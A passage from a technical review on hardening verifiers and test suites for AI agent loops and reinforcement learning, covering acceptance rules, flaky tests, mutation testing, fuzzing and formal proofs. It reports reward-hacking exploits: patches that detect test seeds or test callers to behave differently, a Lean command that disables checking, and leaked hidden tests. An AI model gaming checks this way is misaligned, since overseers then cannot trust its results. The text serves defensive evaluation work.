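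Lock-in may explain some of the rest. An incumbent with a lucky score on a reused set is already hard to replace, and a strict rule makes it even harder. This fits the contrast between fresh and reused items, but Hu and Tang didn't isolate the effect.

The Bayes gate had a different problem on GSM8K, where it ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. It accepted almost as many changes (15 versus 16), and more of them were harmful (9 versus 7). Its estimate of how good the proposals would be came from a single pilot run, which was probably misleading.

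This study did not test the published version of PACE, but a smaller exploratory experiment tried a betting test with adjustable stakes. With 16 items, the test accepted nothing. With 64 items on TREC, it gained 16.0 points for the smaller model, close to the 17.8 gained by greedy acceptance. For the larger model it gained only 5.9, while greedy acceptance gained 15.4. On Banking77 with the smaller model, it changed nothing, while greedy acceptance lost 3.6 points. Each condition had only three runs, so these numbers are rough.

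ZayxShawn's results can be reconciled with these. PACE did best when the loop had either one very large improvement to find or none, and a strict test handles both cases well. On TREC, several moderate improvements were available, but 16 items were too few to confirm them. A strict rule therefore makes the most sense late in a run, when large gains have become rare, or when the starting version is already good.

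### An audit on unused items

Since no acceptance rule reliably improved the final result, Hu and Tang recommend a check that at least keeps selection from inflating the reported result. They set aside 64 items that the loop never uses and score only the starting and final versions on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop uses for selection when it scores four candidates per round on 16 items each.

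In loops with 16 items, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and cut that error to 5.7 points. But the average true gain was 6.2 points, so a single audit often isn't enough to tell whether a run helped. With 128 audit items, the error was 4.4 points. At the rate these errors shrink, getting the standard error down to 2 points would take roughly 430 items.

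The audit stays unbiased only if its results don't influence the search. An engineer who audits ten versions and deploys the one that scores best is using the audit items as another selection set.

### Choosing a rule on a fixed budget

Every rule trades missed gains against false acceptances, and the evaluation budget limits how far it can reduce both. Suppose a loop can run 100 comparisons between a candidate and the incumbent, each on fresh items and with an error of 3 points. The effects of the agent's first 20 proposals average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. After that, the agent runs short of ideas, and its proposals lose 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

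| Rule | Proposals tested | Changes accepted | Expected true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one comparison each | 100 | 40 | −3.5 points |
| Greedy, but stop after 20 proposals | 20 | 10 | +16.9 |
| One comparison each, accept gains above 6 points | 100 | 3 | +6.0 |
| Nine comparisons each, accept average gains above 1 point | 11 | 4 | +11.9 |
| One comparison, then eight more if it is positive; accept average gains above 1 point | 20 | 6 | +19.2 |

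Greedy acceptance gains almost 17 points from the first 20 proposals, then loses more than 20 points on the remaining 80. The 6-point threshold prevents nearly all of that loss but misses most of the early gains. Running nine comparisons per proposal gives accurate decisions, but the budget runs out after only 11 of the 20 early proposals.

The last rule does best here because it uses one comparison to discard the half of the proposals that look bad, then runs eight more on each of the rest. If the agent had only ten good proposals, though, running nine comparisons on each proposal would come out about a point ahead. If someone could tell when the good ideas had run out, stopping a greedy loop then would achieve most of the gain with a fifth of the comparisons.

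The engineer should also reserve some comparisons for an audit. Nine of the 100, used only to compare the first version with the last, would measure the total gain to within about 1 point. The loop would then test about two fewer proposals, losing just under 2 points of expected improvement. That loss is reasonable if someone has to decide whether to deploy the result, but it may be too large if the loop only generates ideas that people will test again anyway.

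## Finding weak tests and hardening them

No acceptance rule can correct a verifier that checks the wrong thing, so the engineer has to repair the verifier. Fixing flaky tests should come first, because most ways of finding gaps in a test suite involve running it on a program known to be right or wrong, and a flaky test can give the wrong result on either.

### Finding flaky tests

The standard way to find flaky tests is to run each test repeatedly on unchanged code. If a test fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To raise that chance to 95%, n has to be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

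| How often the test fails | Runs needed | Time for a ten-minute suite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 weeks |

*Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) cites evidence that finding even half of a suite's flaky tests takes at least 100 reruns on average. Few teams run their tests anywhere near that often. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that, of 155,488 builds developers had rerun on GitHub's CI service, 92% were rerun only once. In a smaller set of 52,610 rerun builds, 68% gave a different result on a later run, and 10,406 of those needed more than one rerun to do so. Developers tend to rerun builds they already suspect, so the 68% doesn't apply to builds in general.

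*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* recommends a few reruns for each change, more every night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flaking. For an agent loop, the natural time for the most reruns is before the loop starts, on the unmodified program.

Some of the runs should shuffle the test order, because repeating a suite in the same order won't expose a test whose result depends on that order. The tool iDFlakies runs the tests in random orders and then repeats particular orders to separate order-dependent tests from other flaky tests. For tests that flake for other reasons, *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) found no alternative to rerunning.

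Once shuffling has exposed an order-dependent test, the usual repair is to isolate its state. One test in an earlier example changed a shared currency setting and broke another test. The Python library pytest can undo such a change when the test ends:

```python
def test_change_currency(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setitem(settings, "currency", "EUR")
```

Temporary folders, separate databases, a fixed clock and fixed random seeds isolate tests from other kinds of state. But isolation can hide a real fault. For example, if a program doesn't close its files, running every test in a fresh process makes the symptom disappear.

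### Quarantine and automated repair

A team that can't repair a flaky test straight away often quarantines it, so the test still runs but its failures no longer block a change. Quarantine can let real faults through, because flaky tests also catch them. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) studied the browser project Chromium, where an average build contained 178 flaky tests. Of 2,343 tests that had revealed a real fault in at least one build, 897 (38%) had been flaky in another. Tools that predict flakiness labelled 76% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky.

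When an agent loop quarantines a flaky test, it replaces random errors with a fixed gap in test coverage. If quarantine is automatic, the agent may even be able to exploit that gap. For example, when an edit introduces a race condition that makes a reliable test flaky, the loop switches off the test that caught the bug. A safer rule is to quarantine a test only if it has flaked on the unmodified program.

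Language models can repair some flaky tests. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Uber that runs a reported test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure and records which functions the program called. A language model then selects the relevant functions and proposes a change to the test. The system sends the change to a developer only if the changed test passes all of 1,000 further runs.

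Over six months, FlakyGuard tried to fix 1,115 flaky tests. It reproduced the failures in 798 of them and produced fixes for 380. Developers accepted 197 of those fixes, or 18% of the tests attempted. It used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but they would still need to reproduce the failures.

A repair can stop a test from being flaky by weakening it. One Uber test required the program to call a function called `UpdateInfo` once, but the program made the call in the background, and the test sometimes finished before the call happened. When the model was given only the test, it changed the requirement to "at most once". The test then passed every time, but it would also have passed if the program never made the call. FlakyGuard also used the program's code, and it made the test wait for the call instead. Developers told the researchers that they didn't want fixes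 that weakened tests.

Clean runs don't reveal this weakening, and they can make a useless fix look effective. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 times in a row without any fix. FlakyGuard also edits only test code, so it can't repair a test that is flaky because of a bug in the program.

### Planting bugs

After dealing with flakiness, the engineer can look for gaps. *Mutation testing* starts with a correct program and makes many copies, each with one small bug. These copies are called mutants. If the test suite passes on a mutant, it can't detect that bug. For example, this function returns the numbers that two lists share, in ascending order and without repeats:

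```python
def common(a, b):
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))

assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
```

A mutant with `|` in place of `&` returns every number in either list, so it fails the test. A mutant with `list` in place of `sorted` passes, because Python happens to store this set in ascending order. A test with numbers that Python stores in a different order would catch the second mutant. For `common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1])`, the mutant returns `[8, 1, 6]` and the correct function returns `[1, 6, 8]`.

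The function comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that lost the order in much the same way and passed all the original tests.

Mutation testing has two main drawbacks. Some mutants behave exactly like the original (swapping `a` and `b` here, for example), and someone has to recognise them and set them aside. If the program doesn't implement a requirement at all, there is no code to mutate, so mutation testing can't show that the tests miss that requirement.

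When a grader checks results rather than code, an engineer can test it by corrupting correct results. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by rescaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows in each table and a minimum value, so it accepted a table whose other results were blank. Agents that tried to cheat on these tasks had missed all five gaps.

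### Testing without knowing the answer

Mutation testing shows that a test is missing, but somebody still has to work out the new test's expected result. Three other methods reduce that work.

*Property-based testing* replaces individual answers with rules that every answer must satisfy. A library generates many inputs, checks the rules on each, and shrinks any failing input to a simpler one. For `common`, two rules are enough:

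```python
@given(lists(integers(0, 20)), lists(integers(0, 20)))
def test_common(a, b):
    r = common(a, b)
    assert all(x < y for x, y in zip(r, r[1:]))
    assert all((x in r) == (x in a and x in b) for x in a + b + r)
```

The first rule requires the result to be in ascending order without repeats, and the second requires it to contain exactly the numbers that are in both lists. The choice of inputs matters as much as the rules, because if the numbers came from a range of billions, the two lists would almost never share a number and nearly every test would check an empty result.

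*Metamorphic testing* compares a program's outputs on related inputs. Swapping the two lists shouldn't change the result of `common`, and adding 100 to every number in both lists should add 100 to every number in the result. The mutant that doesn't sort passes the swap check because it gives the same answer in both cases. It fails the addition check because it returns `[8, 1, 6]` for the original lists and `[106, 108, 101]` for the shifted ones. Nobody has to work out the correct order to catch this bug. But a function that always returns an empty list would pass both checks, which is why metamorphic tests usually supplement other tests.

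*Differential testing* runs the same inputs through two programs and compares the outputs. Liu and colleagues used it to build EvalPlus, which expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. They gave ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and had it generate about 30 difficult inputs. A program then produced around 1,000 more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A model's solution had to match the reference's output on all of them.

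With the larger suite, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Across 26 models, pass rates fell by up to 19.3% in relative terms when each model had one attempt, and by up to 28.9% with 100 attempts. Two models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original suite beat it on the larger one, so the weak tests had also distorted the ranking.

Liu and colleagues then tried to find a smaller suite that worked almost as well. They kept the original tests and added only enough new ones to serve each purpose in the table.

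| Tests added | Tests per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to execute the same branches of code as the full suite | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong solutions by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Enough for all three purposes | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All | 764 | 76.2% |

Choosing tests by the mutants they caught worked better than choosing them by the code they executed. Choosing them by the real mistakes they caught from other models worked better still, though that suite also had more tests. An agent loop constantly produces wrong candidates, which are an easy source of realistic bugs. They can be saved and rerun to check that every new version of the test suite still rejects them.

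Differential testing depends on the reference program being correct. Liu and colleagues found that 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%) were wrong and had to rewrite them. A program can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Rajan compared 873 agent-written patches, all of which had passed their tests, with the reference fixes for the same tasks. Developers had used this collection of patches to train a coding model. Rajan found that 61% of the patches behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, but only 19% did so on a case that the task described. Language models reviewed that 19% and judged about a third of them, or 7% of all the patches, to be wrong. One of the patches judged wrong checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table.

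### Fuzzing a verifier before training

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of odd or random inputs to see where it fails. In June 2026, Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to the verifiers that reward models during reinforcement learning:

1. Take some tasks with known answers.
2. Generate completions of known correctness, most of them wrong in ways that might fool a verifier.
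3. Run each one through both the verifier and a stricter version of it.
4. Examine the completions that only the stricter version rejects, fix the verifier, and repeat with new variations.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and a completion reads "I first get 12, so the final answer is 15." A verifier that takes the first number it finds will accept this completion. Ray's buggy maths verifier worked this way and accepted 83% of the wrong completions. The next table shows a similar test of a verifier for tool calls, which are structured requests that a model writes to run another program. Each row adds one check to those above it.

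| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| No other text around the request | 0 |

Ray planted these bugs, so the rates don't show how common they are in practice. The zero also applies only to the cases Ray generated. But an optimiser can find such bugs quickly. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that could see only the reward found an answer that fooled the buggy maths verifier within two attempts.

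Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths completions. All ten mentioned the right number but never marked a final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on the rules of the task. A stricter checker rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct ones. A checker for tool calls, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong examples, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore count unparseable inputs separately, or a checker that can't parse anything will appear to catch every wrong answer.

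A model's own answers can also help identify which test suites to repair first. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 sampled solutions per programming task to predict which suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false acceptances.

### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

Good tests are of little use if the agent can edit them. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a Google system that optimises programs for the company's AI chips. The system writes its test suite before optimisation starts, then freezes it so that the agents writing the programs can't change it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing agent described earlier, removes an agent's changes to test files before grading. Freezing a suite also preserves its gaps. Most of MaxKernel's tests tolerate numerical errors of about 1%, so a faster but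 slightly less accurate program would still pass.

Hiding the tests makes it harder to write code that fits only the tested cases. Rajan had a model attack two benchmarks of command-line tasks, with and without access to the tests. It found exploits in three of the 129 tasks, and only after reading the tests. Hiding the tests helped less on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The attacks found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks there, even though the maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731.

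Hiding tests gives the agent less feedback. The agents that rebuilt a data table without access to its tests left out many of the tested behaviours. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent one set of tests to work with and use a hidden set to decide what to accept. Because the hidden set is reused, the agent should learn as little as possible from its results.

The agent's environment can leak answers even when the tests are hidden. In ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta, an agent has to rebuild a program it can run but not read. The container has no internet access, source code, version history or tests. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a commercial benchmark built on the same idea, adds agents that try to exploit each task before the task is released.

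Sealing an environment is hard to get right the first time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, whose developers audited the environments before training and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One public environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another exposed the original fix in its version history, and a third had left reference solutions on another branch of the code. The developers found such problems by reading what the agents did.

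The most direct protection is to measure the outcome outside the agent's environment. The grader copies the finished program to a machine the agent never had access to, runs it there with its own clock and tests, and ignores whatever the agent reported. This stops the agent from editing the timer or the scorer, but its program can still detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In one of Rajan's examples, a patch checked which functions had called it and skipped its own change if one of them was a test.

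These measures can reduce exploits without blocking honest solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with tool-using agents in which hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed stayed the same.

### When stricter checks reject correct work

Other attempts at hardening have introduced new errors. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits, then ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). The faults in the tests included a wrong import path and a check that reversed the function's documented behaviour.

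A language model acting as a judge didn't reliably identify the good tests. It declared that 92 of the tests would block their exploit. Running the tests settled 61 of those cases. Only 31 of the tests worked, while 14 rejected the reference solution and 16 accepted the exploit. Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats a figure from an earlier version of this work, that the procedure repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60. When Rajan later ran the tests, three of the 11 tasks turned out not to need repair, and only two of the other eight repairs held up. (A bug had also given many of the tests the wrong exploit to block.)

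Larger suites have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of the programming benchmark MBPP in which only about half of the solutions that passed the original tests but failed the expanded ones were actually wrong.

Changing how a grader runs can cause false rejections even if the tests stay the same. Some agents have used the network to download existing fixes, so graders increasingly run without network access. But a correct patch may then fail because it needs a package that the grader would normally download. Ding and colleagues tested two ways to run SWE-Bench Pro's tests offline, using patches that the ordinary grader had accepted.

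The benchmark's own offline option turns off the network. This changed the conditions for only 59 patches, all written in Go, and none were rejected. If the 59 were independent, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 5%. By the same calculation as for flaky tests, ruling out a rate of 3% would take 99 such patches without a rejection, and ruling out 1% would take 299. The 59 patches came from only 25 tasks, so they provide somewhat less evidence than the calculation assumes.

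The other method stores the packages that the reference solution needs in a local cache. Ding and colleagues tried it on 11 tasks whose reference solutions had changed their package versions, since these were the most likely to cause trouble. The reference solutions passed on all 11. But the cached grader rejected six of 15 patches that the ordinary grader had accepted for these tasks. On one task, three models had each used a package version that the reference didn't need, so the cache lacked it and their code didn't build. All six patches passed once the researchers added the packages that each one required. Because the researchers chose these tasks deliberately, we can't use this rejection rate to estimate the rate for tasks in general.

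The cached grader would have passed the usual validation, which checks only that the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. A grader that accepted only exact copies of the reference would pass the same validation, and so would one that accepted any non-empty patch. Finding out whether a grader rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones takes several correct solutions written independently of the reference, along with some plausible wrong ones.

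### Can agents write the tests?

Agents know the names of these methods but don't use them well without guidance. In one set of 2026 trials, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an implementation of the file-compression format Zstandard, and hidden tests checked the result. The prompts recommended different methods, including property-based testing, fuzzing and formal proof, with 160 runs for each. None of these prompts clearly did better than one that didn't mention testing.

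Most of the agents applied the methods superficially. When the prompt recommended differential testing, none of them built two complete implementations to compare, and some wrote the same code twice with the same bug in both copies. When it recommended fuzzing, they mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid almost immediately. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated random data in a valid format, and about half of those found real bugs.

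The agents were better at predicting where bugs would occur. They recognised, for example, that it would be easy to read a stream of bits in the wrong direction. But at least one tested for this mistake with data that was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed on a program that had the bug. The trials covered one model and mainly one kind of program, and didn't test what agents can do with step-by-step direction from an experienced tester.

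Tests written by agents become much more useful when a program checks each one before adding it to the suite. In later work, Rajan kept a new test only if the reference solution passed it and a known wrong solution failed it. This produced a usable test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a model's training data. The filter removes tests that are broken or don't detect the mistake, but it can miss tests so narrow that they reject other correct solutions, because it runs each test on only one correct solution.

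### What a proof settles

A *formal proof* can cover every possible input, while the methods so far try only a finite number. The programmer writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and a program called a proof checker checks every step of the argument that the code satisfies it. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, no input can make the code violate the statement, and rerunning the check won't change the result.

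The statement being proved may still not match what people want. Suppose it only requires a sorting function to return its output in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is valid. The statement also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input, the same number of times. If speed or memory matters, the statement has to cover that too.

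Such mistakes are common even in benchmarks designed for formal proof. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five benchmarks for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Some statements were trivially true or impossible to prove. Translating ordinary questions into formal ones also introduces errors. In one system that translated a model's answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, and presumably most of the others had valid proofs of the wrong statement.

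The software around the proof checker can also have gaps. In one of Rajan's attacks, a submission defined a custom proof command that switched off part of Lean's checking, and the benchmark accepted the result.

Mutation testing can also help find a weak statement. Before asking an agent for a proof, the engineer can write a few deliberately wrong programs, such as the sorting function that returns an empty list, and try to prove that they satisfy the statement. If any of these proofs succeeds, the statement needs another condition.
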